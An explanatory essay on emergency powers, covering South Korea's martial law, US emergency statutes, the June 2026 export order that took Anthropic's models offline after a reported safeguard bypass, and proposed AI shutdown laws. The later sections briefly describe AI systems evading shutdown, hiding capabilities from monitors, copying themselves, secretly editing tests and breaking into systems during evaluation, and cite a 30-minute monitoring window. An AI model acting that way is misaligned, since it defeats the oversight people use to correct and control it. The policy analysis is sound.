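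When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it attributed the assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. About 2,000 people had gathered outside the assembly's main gate. Many soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force, and if they had followed Yoon's order promptly, there would probably have been no vote.

South Korean history provides a rough test of how far a constitution's wording alone can restrain a government. The constitution in force in May 1980 also obliged the president to end martial law if a majority of the assembly demanded it. Members were due to meet on 20 May to consider doing so. On the night of 17 May, the generals who controlled the government extended martial law to the whole country and banned political activity, and soldiers then kept the members out of the building. The army later killed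 large numbers of protesters in the city of Gwangju. Nearly the same clause failed in 1980 and worked within hours in 2024, although the two cases differed in much besides the soldiers' behaviour, including how firmly the government controlled the army and the press.

The clause still mattered in 2024. Because of it, legislators knew where to go and how many votes they needed, and the crowd knew whom to protect. After the vote, an officer who hesitated could say that the constitution now required the president to end martial law. Without the clause, the assembly could have condemned martial law but would have had to impeach Yoon to do anything more, which took eleven days and two attempts. Yoon's opponents also happened to control the assembly. If his party had held the majority, the outcome would have depended on its members, and only 18 of its 108 took part in the vote.

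The assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December. The Constitutional Court removed him by eight votes to none on 4 April 2025, 111 days after it received the case (Hong 2025, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). Yoon had argued that courts could not review such a political decision, and that he had meant martial law only as a warning about the opposition. The judges answered that the constitution requires an actual crisis, regardless of how the president sees the situation, and that a president cannot declare martial law as a warning. They accepted that the opposition had obstructed him, sometimes unfairly, but he could have vetoed its bills, gone to court or tried to persuade the voters.

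The South Korean judges had little trouble deciding that there was no emergency on 3 December, despite Carl Schmitt's view that no rule could settle whether one exists. It helped that the streets were quiet and the courts were open. Judges would find it much harder to contradict a president who acted during a real but moderate crisis.

Yoon's criminal cases have produced heavy sentences, most of which are not final. In February 2026 a Seoul court found that he had led an insurrection intended to paralyse the assembly, and sentenced him to life in prison (Connor, 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*). Prosecutors have asked for the death penalty on appeal, and the judges plan to rule on 26 January 2027 (Hwang, 2026, *Two years after martial law*). A seven-year sentence became final in July 2026. It was mainly for using his bodyguards to obstruct investigators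 who came to detain him.

The seven-year sentence also covers a document that officials prepared after martial law had ended. The constitution requires ministers to countersign a president's acts, but nobody had signed the declaration of martial law, so the officials produced a proclamation with the missing signatures. In November 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Han Duck-soo, the former prime minister, for signing the document and having it destroyed. Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026) reports that the judges counted what Han did during martial law as participation in the insurrection, but not his earlier role in arranging the cabinet meeting. They sent his case back for a new decision. The countersigning requirement did not stop Yoon, but the forgery gave prosecutors clear evidence that the people around him knew something was wrong.

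Yoon had also approved drone flights into North Korea, hoping it would respond with a provocation that justified martial law. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court reduced his sentence for this from 30 years to 23, but called the plan "highly reprehensible" (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). A strict threshold for emergency powers gives an unscrupulous president a reason to create the conditions that would meet it. Gross's model has the same weakness, because the public may judge an official leniently for averting a disaster without knowing that the official provoked it.

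South Korea has exposed Yoon to the kind of personal risk that Gross wants officials who break the law to face, and the risk is greater than in any other case in this history. But Yoon has not made the open admission that Gross also wants. He insists that he used a lawful power in the public interest, according to DW, so his judges had to establish both the facts and the illegality over his objections.

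### The United States: emergencies that rarely end

The American constitution has no general set of rules for emergencies (Defense One, *What Trump Could Do If He Declares a State of Emergency*, 2018), and presidents rely mostly on statutes. In the early 1970s, a Senate committee found about 470 statutory provisions giving the president extra powers in an emergency. It also found four declared emergencies still in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933.

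The National Emergencies Act, which Congress passed in 1976, requires a president who declares an emergency to publish the declaration and name the statutes he intends to use. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. But the Act does not define an emergency, and the president can renew one as often as he likes by sending Congress a notice. Because he does not need anyone's approval to renew, the one-year limit barely constrains him.

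The drafters relied instead on letting Congress end any emergency by a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in both houses and does not go to the president. The Supreme Court removed this check in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and the immigration service had decided to let him stay, but the House of Representatives used a power in the immigration statute to cancel that decision. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. This reasoning also ruled out the concurrent resolution in the National Emergencies Act.

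Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution to end an emergency. The president can veto the resolution, so ending an emergency against the president's wishes takes two-thirds of both houses. This is close to the reverse of Ackerman's scheme, which requires a large majority to continue an emergency rather than to end one.

After Congress refused to pay for most of the wall that Donald Trump wanted on the Mexican border, he declared a national emergency on 15 February 2019. His proclamation cited a "border security and humanitarian crisis" (quoted in Weitzman 2021), and he used emergency powers to redirect military construction money to the wall. The House voted to end the emergency by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41, with twelve Republican senators joining the Democrats. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override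 him. Under Ackerman's rules, the emergency would have needed the support of 51 senators to survive even its first vote, and only 41 voted to keep it.

Congress has used the Act successfully only once, in April 2023, when Joe Biden signed a resolution that ended the Covid-19 emergency a month earlier than he had planned. The Act also requires Congress to meet every six months to consider whether each emergency should continue, but for decades Congress ignored this duty. In March 2025 the House majority adopted a rule that the days of the session would not count towards the Act's deadline for a vote on Trump's tariffs.

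Around fifty national emergencies were in force in the United States by early 2026. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian assets after students had seized the American embassy in Tehran. *Manufactured Emergencies* (2020) notes that the country had by then been under at least one emergency for forty years. Most of these emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments, criminals and companies, and Congress broadly supports them, so the number is less alarming than it sounds. But they have made declaring an emergency a routine step in foreign policy, so a new declaration attracts little attention.

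In 2025 Trump stretched a routine statute by becoming the first president to use it for tariffs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for most US sanctions, lets the president "regulate" imports during an emergency that arises from an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat. Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit and imposed tariffs on goods from almost every country.

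The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against President Trump in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on 20 February 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the power to tax belongs to Congress, and that Congress had not given it to the president in a statute that never mentions tariffs or duties. The Court did not decide whether a decades-long trade deficit could be an emergency. The emergency declarations stayed in force, and the president kept his other powers under them.

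The review came after importers had paid well over $100 billion, though that harm is easier to undo than imprisonment because money can be refunded. Trump announced a new tariff the same day under a 1974 trade statute, which caps the rate at 15% and the duration at 150 days unless Congress extends it. Congress had thus already written a tariff power that expires, but Trump had first chosen one with no such time limit.

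Courts in all three countries were more willing to interpret the limits of a power than the usual account of timid judges suggests. Canadian and South Korean judges also ruled on whether there was an emergency, which they could do because their laws define one. American judges avoided that question, and the National Emergencies Act contains no definition they could have applied.

### What happens across many countries

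Three countries are too few to tell whether emergency clauses do more good than harm. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have compared the constitutions of most of the world's states, and about nine in ten of these constitutions contain such a clause. They built an index of how much power each clause gives the executive, based on who may declare an emergency, who has to approve it and which extra powers follow.

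*Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022) tests whether constitutional emergency clauses save lives in natural disasters, where a government has an obvious use for extra authority. It finds, unexpectedly, that the more advantages a constitution gives the executive in an emergency, the more people die in a disaster of a given severity. Basic human rights also suffer more where it is easier to declare an emergency. According to the paper, the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power and neglect the relief effort.

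The data don't establish that explanation. States with weak administrations and a history of unrest may write stronger emergency clauses, and they would also lose more people in an earthquake for reasons unrelated to the constitution, such as poor building standards. Researchers can adjust for income and the type of government, but not for everything that leads a country to choose one clause over another. Constitutions also rarely change, so few countries have faced similar disasters under different rules.

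In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney followed 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to decline while under a declared state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if the risk in an ordinary year were 4%, it would be 7% in an emergency, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage to democracy.

The figure is consistent with what happened in Weimar, but it does not show that emergencies cause democratic decline. A leader who already intends to weaken parliament may declare an emergency as the first step, as Yoon did, and would look for another method if the constitution had no such power. The Niskanen Center cites John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino's observation that unstable democracies use emergency powers far more than stable ones, often to protect the incumbent government from its opponents. An insurgency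 or an economic collapse can also cause both the emergency and the decline. Some of the association may come from how researchers measure democracy, because an emergency that restricts the press and public meetings lowers a country's score while it lasts.

The studies give some support to one part of Ackerman's design, since rights fared worse where an emergency was easy to declare. They offer little evidence about Gross's. Researchers can count declared emergencies because governments publish them, but nobody has a list of the times when officials quietly broke the law in a crisis, or considered it and held back. If a country without an emergency clause appears to have fewer abuses, it may actually have fewer, or some may be missing from the data.

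## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The department used export control law, the rules on what companies may send abroad, and did not declare an emergency. No government official had used that law before to restrict access to an AI model.

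### From release to recall and back

Anthropic had released both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked dangerous requests, especially requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull its latest model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at the company said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without details. The formal letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary,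 arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

A reporter's post, *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, describes an exchange between Lutnick and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei told Lutnick that the ban meant the company could not offer the model at all, and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." If the post is accurate, Lutnick used a rule about foreigners to take a product away from Americans, which export law does not let him order directly.

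On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to his letter, which Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Lutnick confirmed the change on X (Fortune, 2026). In return, according to 9to5Mac, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

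### A serious failure or a minor one

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the administration's account in a post on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks compared the result to a working cyber weapon (quoted in Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after he refused, Tom's Hardware reports. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

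Anthropic described the flaw as narrow. It said that by 12 June the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known software weaknesses. In later tests, many less capable models found the same weaknesses. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one of them, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. The company argued that recalling models over flaws this narrow would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet build safeguards that nobody can bypass.

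Anthropic has an interest in calling the flaw minor, but it named the other models, so the government or a competitor could refute the claim if it were false. Its account is weaker on the refused request, which it doesn't mention in either of its two statements. By the end of June it had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. Sacks could say that the company fixed the flaw quickly once it had to. The company could answer that officials might have got the same fix without an order if they had allowed more than 90 minutes.

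Officials also gave different conditions for ending the ban. Sacks wanted the flaw fixed, while the official who spoke to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) said the model had to stay locked until the government strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps in a few weeks.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for such assessments. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix and found both versions extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, because strong safeguards can still have a significant weakness.

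### Whether using a model is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for sending certain technologies abroad. The department normally makes a new rule after public notice and comment, but it can skip this by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, because it applied to every foreigner in the world instead of particular customers.

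The department kept the letter secret, but Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the provisions that Lutnick cited. One concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered citizens of every foreign country. Lutnick also did not explain what military intelligence use the models had. Another provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

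It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, they send a question over the internet and get an answer, but the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy, stay on the company's servers. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to their home country. But the department has explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

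The government could answer that foreign competitors can copy much of a model's ability by training their own model on a huge number of its answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. But programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with enough effort, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out, and the rules still don't treat giving a foreigner the program as releasing its source code.

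Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and found its legal framework at least plausible on its face. He had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in another lawsuit, so he was not inclined to excuse the administration, but he wrote on 15 June, before the letter was public. He thought an answer containing information needed for a cyberattack might itself count as controlled technology, which would justify blocking such answers. To justify blocking the whole model, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards did not work, which is in dispute. He also pointed out that in January the House had passed a bill extending export controls to remote use. The members may only have wanted to remove doubt, but they would probably not have passed it if the power had already been clear.

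No court ruled on the order's legality while it was in force. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, asked a federal judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. Anthropic did not sue over the order. Another law firm, HSF Kramer, concluded that companies in this position may do better by negotiating. That may be sound advice, but if companies follow it, a government can stretch the meaning of a statute for a few weeks without a judge ruling on it. By contrast, Trump's tariffs reached the Supreme Court because importers had paid money they wanted back.

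### What the order achieved, and who could check it

Fable 5 was offline less than five hours after the letter arrived. The informal request earlier that day had failed, and the letter differed mainly in being a legal order backed by penalties. The officials in Gross's model can act through their own soldiers or detectives, but a government that wants an AI model offline usually needs a private company to switch it off. A company has more reason to obey an order that looks lawful than one the government admits is illegal.

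The order was also easy to reverse because Fable 5 had never left Anthropic's servers, so the company could switch it back on within a day. The same approach would do little about a model whose weights people had already downloaded. The interruption also did some harm. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the order "baffling", partly because allied governments were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

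This was accommodation by stretching an existing statute. The Commerce Department decided that there was a danger, what Anthropic had to do about it and when the danger had passed. Kessler testified that no other department had reviewed the letter or was required to, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. No judge approved the order beforehand, and Congress did not vote on it afterwards.

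On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the office of one of them, Rep. Liccardo, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether models still on sale could do the same things, and who would decide when access could return. A statutory procedure would have required the department to answer most of these questions before acting.

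The public knew about the shutdown immediately because customers lost service. The government was much less open about its grounds for the order. It never conceded that the order might be illegal, so nobody had an admission to judge. Lutnick and his officials also had little to lose. A court might have cancelled the order, and legislators could ask hostile questions, but Anthropic and its customers bore the losses. Captain Little, by contrast, had to pay for the ship he seized, though Congress later reimbursed him.

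The licence requirement is gone, but the statute is unchanged and companies now know how the department reads it. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. In July Kessler told legislators that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they do not use the scheme. The administration had also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and OpenAI did so. Gross warns that exceptional measures spread in this way, and these restrictions spread within a few weeks.

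### The earlier fight with the Pentagon

Many observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, because the two were already in court. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

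On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic three days to drop them. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its models on the grounds that they were essential to national security. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defense contractors from doing business with the company.

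On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She observed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures. She also thought that officials who truly feared sabotage would not have threatened to declare the company essential or kept negotiating a contract with it.

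On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the statute at deceptive acts by hostile actors (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026, by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s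 Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing.

Hegseth encouraged suspicion that the June order was connected to the Pentagon's decision to throw Anthropic out when he celebrated the order as proof that the decision had been right. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks denied any connection. The warning had come from one of Anthropic's investors, and the department lifted the controls soon after Anthropic fixed the flaw. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that officials were worried about powerful models in general. OpenAI accepted those limits, so nobody knows whether it would have received a similar letter if it had refused.

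The evidence of a vindictive motive is therefore weaker for June than for February. But the Commerce Department had published no standard for when a flaw justifies withdrawing a model, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the order was motivated by security or spite.

### The power Amodei had asked for

Two days before the order, Amodei had called for the government to have a power of this kind in his 10 June essay "Policy on the AI Exponential". He proposed that a qualified third party test the most advanced models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government should be able "to block or deter deployment" of a model if the assessment showed unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head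 of AI research, blamed the order on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering".

Amodei was asking for a legalised emergency power that relied on a technical assessment instead of a judge's warrant. Testing before release avoids the time pressure of Dershowitz's torture warrants, because a developer can wait for the results. But Amazon's researchers found the flaw in Fable 5 after Anthropic, the American and British governments and others had tested it for thousands of hours. A statute would therefore also need a quick procedure for models already in use, and whoever applied it would again have to decide based on early and disputed evidence.

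Rozenshtein wanted Congress to write such a statute, with real standards and a defined process. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler expected the government to develop more rules for releasing advanced models, but told Self that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

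## Proposed legal powers to shut down AI in Britain and the United States

Lawmakers in Britain and the United States have proposed letting the government order a company to limit or switch off an AI model or the data centre that runs it. British MPs put forward their proposal before the order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, and two members of the US House of Representatives introduced theirs six weeks after the order. Both proposals would create legal emergency powers, but neither has become law.

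### The American bill

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems. They were also responding to the June order. Lieu called export control "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies" and complained that it left officials no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

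The bill applies to companies that sell access to an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and earned them at least $500 million in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down completely. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules. The agency could also require intermediate steps, such as slowing a system down or moving its users to an earlier version. California's legislature passed a bill with a similar requirement in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

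The secretary of homeland security could order a company to use these controls after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
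- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires harm. Read literally, the fourth kind could cover a coding model that secretly edits a test so that its program appears to pass. That reading would let the secretary shut down almost any advanced model.

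In another respect the trigger is narrow, because it covers only incidents that have already happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the June order and the OpenAI incident, but the bill fits neither well. The flaw that Amazon's researchers reported in June is the kind of test result the bill excludes. OpenAI's models did real damage to an outsider's security, but during an evaluation. The government could argue that a test ends when a model leaves its controlled environment, and OpenAI could answer that the bill never defines "other structured testing".

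The agency could not fix this by issuing a rule. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agency would determine which incidents count, but the bill lets it update only the definitions of the companies and technologies covered.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users about the order where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance to be heard. At that rate, a company that barely met the revenue threshold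 would lose a year's revenue from the model in 25 days.

The bill sets no end date for the order and does not assign anyone to decide when the danger has passed. It also provides no compensation for a company or its customers if the order proves to be a mistake. The secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill gives no deadline for the report and does not require Congress to vote.

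The House of Representatives referred the bill, H.R. 9917, to committee. Rep. Ted Lieu's office has pressed Congress to pass it this year. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The British amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the British power as an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. Eleven other MPs signed it, one of them an independent and the rest from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes how the campaign group worked with Sobel on the amendment. ControlAI also supports the American bill.

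The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), usually called new clause 12, would let ministers make regulations giving a secretary of state "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one. The secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

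This trigger works better than the American one for an attack in progress. A minister could act once an AI system had broken into the electricity grid's computers, before anyone had lost power, and could not act merely because a model had concealed something. But the clause covers only AI systems that a company has made available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. It would not cover an attack by a model that its developer was still testing, even though Sobel's supporters worry most about new and poorly understood systems. Switching off a British data centre also would not stop a model running in Virginia.

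New clause 12 covers preparation better than the American bill does. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure channel open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a recurrence before reopening. Failing to meet these requirements would be an offence. The clause does not expressly make it an offence to refuse the shutdown itself, although the regulations could.

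The minister would have to give Parliament a report giving reasons within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. Neither House would have to approve the shutdown, and it could continue indefinitely.

Under the provision on courts, the High Court could cancel or change the minister's requirements and order compensation, but an operator could apply only when officials take enforcement action over a suspected offence. An operator suspected of breaking the rules could therefore seek compensation under the clause, but not one that switched off its data centre as soon as the minister asked. An operator that complied could still seek judicial review, in which English courts can declare a decision unlawful but seldom award damages.

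Sobel spoke for new clause 12 on 16 June, four days after the order against Anthropic. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the House voted on three other amendments that day and rejected them all. The clause never came to a vote, and the bill went to the House of Lords without it.

### Powers that British ministers already have or are seeking

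The government wants a different power in the same bill, one that would let a minister give directions to regulated companies for reasons of national security. In the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister in the Lords, proposed extending this power to products and services that such companies buy from others. A minister could then order a power company or hospital to stop using a particular AI service. The service would keep running for everyone else, but such an order might be enough to deal with an attack through one vulnerable supplier.

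These directions must be necessary and proportionate, and the minister must normally consult the company and its supplier first. However, the minister could invoke national security to skip the consultation, withhold the reasons or forbid the company to mention the direction. Parliament would get an annual report giving the number of directions and the kinds of services involved. In an urgent case, the minister could also add companies to the list of those that can receive directions without first asking Parliament, but the addition would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved it.

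Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled amendments to strengthen the checks. One would let a company appeal to a tribunal if a minister fined it for disobeying a direction. The tribunal would decide whether the minister was right, not just whether the decision was lawful. The fine would be suspended until the tribunal ruled, but the company would still have to obey the direction. Another of his proposals would give the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, powers of inspection and enforcement.

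Britain also has a general emergency statute, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets ministers make almost any rule an Act of Parliament could, if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or if war or terrorism threatens serious damage to security. Serious disruption of energy supplies or communications can qualify. Ministers could therefore probably already order a data centre to shut down during a severe AI attack, provided that other existing laws were not enough. The rules lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days of receiving them, and they expire after at most 30 days, though ministers can make them again.

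The main argument for a separate AI power is that emergency regulations can compel an operator to switch off a system, but once an attack has begun it is too late to install a cut-off or train people to use it. This supports the part of new clause 12 about equipment and exercises. It is a weaker reason to give a minister a second power without the time limit and votes that Parliament attached to emergency regulations.

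### The texts side by side

Canada's Emergencies Act is a useful standard for both proposals, because it was written to limit a government that had abused an earlier statute.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | New clause 12 | Canada's Emergencies Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A past incident outside testing | A compromised system and a catastrophic risk | A threat to security that other laws cannot deal with |
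| Who decides | Secretary of homeland security | One secretary of state | The cabinet |
| Evidence | No stated standard | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable grounds |
| Duration | No limit | No limit | 30 days unless extended |
| Court review | Appeals court, on a petition within 60 days | High Court, after enforcement action | Ordinary judicial review |
| Legislature | Report, with no deadline | Report in seven days and a debate if possible | Vote in both houses, and either can end the emergency |
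| Penalty for disobedience | Up to $20 million a day | An offence, with the penalty left open | Fine or up to five years in prison |
| Compensation | None | Possible after enforcement action | Reasonable compensation for losses |
| Inquiry into the government's decision | None | None | Compulsory |

Both proposals require an investigation of the company afterwards. American officials would audit whether it had obeyed the order, and British operators would have to explain what went wrong in their data centres. Neither proposal would require anyone to investigate whether the secretary had been right to act, which was the purpose of Canada's inquiry.

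Under Bruce Ackerman's scheme, the order against Anthropic, which lasted 18 days, would have needed one simple-majority vote. Under either shutdown proposal, it could have lasted for months without a vote. The British government's 28-day rule comes closest to Ackerman's automatic lapse, but only the company's place on the list lapses, and anything the minister has already done remains valid. The minister could also make new regulations the next day, a loophole that Ackerman tried to close.

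Requiring a legislative vote on every order may be excessive. American aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes, and few people thought that Congress should have voted on it. Switching off one product is also less serious than imprisoning people without trial, the case Ackerman had in mind. But aviation regulators apply detailed published standards, and independent investigators examine the crashes. An AI shutdown power with neither safeguard has more need of time limits and legislative control, at least when an order would affect millions of users or last more than a few weeks.

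### Objections to a shutdown power

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it "dangerously unclear" who would use these powers, what they would switch off and when that would be justified. The British and American texts both name the person who decides, but they are much less clear about when a shutdown is justified, particularly the American one. Its sponsors could reply that nobody knows what form the next incident will take, so a precise list of triggers would soon be out of date. Carl Schmitt made the same point about emergencies in general. Even with a vague trigger, though, a statute can specify how long an order lasts and who must confirm it.

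Other critics doubt that a shutdown would work. Semafor reports that AI models have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable their off switches. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imagined attack in which an AI system has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A legal order to a company that has lost control in this way achieves nothing. The British clause would partly address this, because cutting off a building's power does not require a password, but that also fails if the model has copied itself to another country. A legal order is more useful against less extreme failures. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours in June, and a company that hesitates for commercial reasons may need to be compelled.

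How quickly companies could respond is uncertain. According to Goryachev (2026), OpenAI told members of Congress in September that the staff who watch its AI agents have 30 minutes to check whether a safety alert is real, after which a person decides what to do. An automated attack can do a lot of damage in half an hour. The American bill would require companies to have working controls but does not mention drills, and the shutdown standards it tells the agency to publish would be voluntary. Congress could add new clause 12's emergency exercises to the bill at little cost.

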